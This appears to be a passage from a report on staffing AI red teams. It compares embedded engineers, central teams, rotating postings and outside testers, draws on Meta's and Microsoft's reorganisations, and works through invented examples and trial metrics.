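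That day adds up to 4.4 weeks over a 44-week working year. This is shorter than one of the bank's five-week operations, so a champion with this much time can't replace a tester.

10x describes champions as its current practice and full-time specialists as a possible next step. The plan is reasonable, but 10x gives no figures on faults or delays to show that it works. An organisation with high-risk AI may need full-time specialists before champions. For example, if a company's first AI system decides who gets emergency care, that system may need a full-time specialist long before the company has enough teams for a champions programme.

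### Alternating between the two posts

No company seems to have published an account of testers who regularly alternate between a central red team and a product team. *What a Security Engineer & Software Engineer Learned by Swapping Roles* (Sheridan, 2020) describes the nearest example, a swap at Salesforce. A senior security engineer joined the company's runtime team, and a senior infrastructure engineer moved to security. They said the swap taught them how their teams could work together more efficiently. It involved only two people, and neither was testing AI.

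Alternating between central and embedded work should keep an engineer in touch with new attacks without losing detailed knowledge of a system. The main drawback is the time spent learning the system at the start of each posting. If this takes six weeks, as assumed for replacements at the bank, it takes up 27% of a six-month posting and 14% of a one-year posting. Postings should therefore probably last at least a year, with a few weeks' overlap between the outgoing and incoming engineers.

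An engineer who returns to the central team shouldn't immediately test the system they have just left, because they may have written some of its defences. With only two or three central testers, this rule could make it hard to find anyone who is free.

### What happened when Meta dispersed its team

In November 2023, Meta dispersed its central Responsible AI team and moved its safety staff into product groups. Most of the team went to generative AI and some to AI infrastructure, according to Kaur (2023), in *Meta moves members of its Responsible AI team to other groups*. Meta said it wanted them closer to the development of core products, which is also the usual argument for embedded testers. The team had already shrunk because Meta laid off some members earlier that year, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*.

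Meta doesn't seem to have published any results that show whether its products became safer. Much of what is public since then concerns further reorganisations and cuts:

- **May 2025:** Meta split a large AI organisation into smaller teams to speed up product development, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). NPR reported in the same month that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments.
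- **Later in 2025:** Meta divided its AI division into four groups. This was its fourth AI restructuring in six months, by a count that Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring* takes from The Information.
- **October 2025:** Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk team but kept human review for high or novel risks, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025).
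- **June 2026:** Meta hired three founders and other staff of Virtue AI, a start-up whose tools included automated red teaming. Axios' *Meta poaches Virtue AI bigwigs to boost security* (2026) reports that the founders were to report to two executives in Meta's AI organisation.
- **October 2026:** Meta said it was letting the Virtue AI hires go. A spokesperson blamed clashing work styles, according to Gold (2026), in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI*.

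Staff inside product groups are affected whenever the company reorganises those groups, as Meta did repeatedly. Central staff are also vulnerable: The Week cites reports that Meta's 2025 job cuts followed executives' frustration with the risk team for slowing down product development. These events don't show that embedding made Meta's products less safe. The Responsible AI team wasn't a red team, and the people who lost their jobs in 2025 mostly reviewed privacy and integrity risks.

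A company that spreads its testers across teams should keep one person in charge of all of them. That person should know which systems have a tester and be able to object when a reorganisation leaves a system without one.

### What outside testers add

Outside testers can supply expertise that a company needs for only a few weeks a year, and they don't depend on its managers for promotion. Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, launched in July 2026, has two parts that contribute in different ways.

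One part gives money to labs at 18 universities. *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support* (Pistorius, 2026) reports that the University of Washington received $25,000 for Tseng's research, and NYU (2026) reports a gift of the same size for its Alignment Research Group. If all 18 gifts were this large, they would total $450,000. OpenAI apparently paid outside experts roughly $100 an hour to test GPT-4, and at that rate $25,000 would pay for about six weeks of one person's time.

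Microsoft does not require results in return for these gifts, because it wants the labs to pursue independent research. That research may improve red teaming in general, but a company that copied the scheme could not count the research as a test of its own systems.

The other part is a network of specialists who can join operations directly, such as people who know a particular language, region or kind of attack. Microsoft already works with eight firms and government institutes that have expertise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation* argues that only government institutes and the agencies they work with have the national security expertise that some tests need.

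The bank has little use for weapons experts, but it could hire outsiders to test its chatbot in a language that none of its testers speaks. It could also use them where a law requires an independent or external tester. However, outsiders know the least about the system when they start, and they usually leave before anyone has fixed the problems. A firm that hopes for another contract also has a reason to please whoever hired it, so the product manager shouldn't choose the firm.

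### A method for choosing

The choice is easier to make for each system than for the whole organisation.

1. **Estimate the work.** If a system would take up most of a visiting tester's year (five or six operations at the bank), consider giving it an embedded engineer. A system that needs only one or two operations should normally share testers.
2. **Group similar systems.** Put systems in the same group only if one tester could competently attack all of them. Work out the number of central testers for each group separately.
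3. **Check independence.** For each system, name someone who can test it, didn't build it and doesn't report to its manager. This could be a central tester, another system's engineer or an outsider.
4. **Compare the plan with the specialists available.** If there are too few, decide which operations to drop or give to product teams, and have a senior executive approve the list.
5. **Leave some slack.** A team with just enough people for the average year will have long queues when someone leaves or several systems need testing at once.

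The number of systems matters mainly because it determines how much they can share. A central team serving two systems may have too little work to justify several kinds of specialist, while one serving 40 can keep them busy.

More testers won't help much if nobody acts on their findings. Experts interviewed by Mattukat and colleagues mentioned problems with processes and organisation 34 times, but a lack of knowledge or staff only five times. Counting mentions is a crude measure of importance, but a company with a long list of unfixed findings should probably give its developers time to fix them before it hires another tester.

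### Three invented organisations

These examples use the bank's earlier assumptions of five weeks of testing per operation, an extra week for a visitor and 35.2 usable weeks a year per tester.

A group of clinics has a triage assistant that changes every two weeks and needs five red-team operations a year, and a tool that looks for skin cancer in photographs and needs one. Visiting testers from a central team would need 36 weeks for the six operations. That is slightly more than one person can do in a year, so the team would need two people. The systems also have little in common.

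The clinics would do better to embed one engineer with the triage assistant, reporting to a manager outside the product team. The engineer would spend 20 weeks running four operations and have time left for design reviews and fixes. An outside firm would test the photograph tool and run the triage assistant's fifth operation as an independent check. If the engineer resigned, the clinics would have no tester of their own, so the firm's contract should let them order extra tests at short notice.

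Suppose the bank's eight systems still need 24 operations a year, but no longer divided equally. The customer chatbot needs six, four other language-model assistants need three each, and three scoring models need two each. If no tester can handle both kinds of model, a wholly central team needs four people for the language models and two for the scoring models.

The chatbot needs enough work to justify its own engineer. The bank could embed one in the chatbot team to do five of the six operations and have the central team do the sixth. It would then need three central testers for language models and two for scoring models, so the total, including the embedded engineer, would still be six. The average wait for a central tester would be about 4.2 usable weeks for language models and 2.1 for scoring models.

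This result depends heavily on how often the chatbot needs testing. If it needed only three operations a year, five central testers could cover all eight systems, and embedding an engineer would mean hiring a sixth person.

A welfare agency has 40 AI systems. Four assistants need six red-team operations a year each, 12 other systems need two each, and 24 scoring models need one each, for a total of 72 a year. A wholly central team would need 13 testers, but the agency can find only 12 specialists.

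If the agency embeds four of its twelve red team members with the assistants, the other eight have to cover 52 operations, including one independent check of each assistant. This is 312 weeks of work, but eight people have only 281.6 usable weeks, so the agency has to reduce its plans. If the 24 scoring models share a design and rarely change, the central team could test half of them each year while champions repeat saved attacks on the other half.

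The central team would then have 240 weeks of work and be busy 85% of the time. The average wait would be only about three usable weeks, provided that any of the eight could take any operation. If a scoring model changed substantially in a year when it wasn't due for a test, the central team would have to test it anyway.

| Organisation | One engineer per system | Wholly central team | Suggested mix |
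| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinics, 2 systems | 2 | 2 | 1 embedded engineer and an outside firm |
| Bank, 8 systems | 8 | 6 | 1 embedded engineer and 5 central testers |
| Welfare agency, 40 systems | 40 | 13 | 4 embedded engineers, 8 central testers and champions, with 12 fewer operations a year |

### Trying an arrangement before committing to it

The bank could run a year-long trial. It would sort its eight systems into four pairs that are as similar as possible, then toss a coin to decide which system in each pair gets an embedded engineer and which gets visits from the central team. Someone who doesn't know which testers found a fault should rate how serious it is. Before the trial starts, the bank should also write down what result would change its mind.

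A trial with eight systems is very small. Even if the two models were equally good, one would do better in all four pairs about one time in eight. The trial could reveal a large problem, such as developers ignoring every visiting tester, but it could not show which model is better if the difference is small. Four measures would be useful, though each can mislead.

**Serious findings per tester-week** measures how productive the testing is, but the result depends on which weeks the bank counts. Suppose the embedded engineer makes six serious findings on a system in 15 weeks of testing, a rate of 0.40 a week. The visiting testers also make six, but take 18 weeks, including time to relearn the system, a rate of 0.33. If the bank also counts the engineer's 20 weeks of design reviews and fixes, the engineer's rate drops to 0.17, even though those reviews may have prevented faults that testing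 would otherwise have found.

The count also rises if testers report the same weakness several times or choose easy targets. Microsoft's researchers have found significant problems with the validity of common red-teaming metrics, which can make conclusions about safety unreliable. The bank could compare testers more fairly by hiding the same known faults in test copies of two similar systems and checking how many each tester finds.

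**Time to fix** should run from the day a tester discovers a weakness to the day the fix passes a retest. Starting with the formal report may make an embedded engineer look slower or faster than they are. Easy problems that the engineer and developers solve in conversation would go uncounted, leaving only the hard ones. Averages can also leave out weaknesses that nobody has fixed. If developers fix nine findings in a week each and the tenth is still open after a year, the median is one week even if the tenth is the most dangerous. The bank should therefore also report how many serious findings remain open after 90 days.

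**Retest failures** are fixes that don't stop the attack. A low failure rate may mean that the fixes are good or that the retests are easy. An engineer who helped write a filter may try only the attack's original wording and miss a variation that a stranger would find within ten attempts. Someone from outside the product team should therefore do the retests for both halves of the trial, with the same number of attempts. The bank also needs to count fixes that nobody retested, because they can't show up as failures.

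**Faults first found after release** come closest to measuring what the red team missed, but more users and better monitoring also lead to more reported faults. Microsoft's security response centre processed over 11,000 submissions in 2025, which reflects how many people use and examine its products as well as how many faults they contain. The bank should follow each system for the same length of time after release and compare serious faults per 100,000 uses. Even then, a count of zero may only mean that nobody noticed the faults. For the hiring filter, the bank itself would have to check the decisions for signs of unfair rejections.
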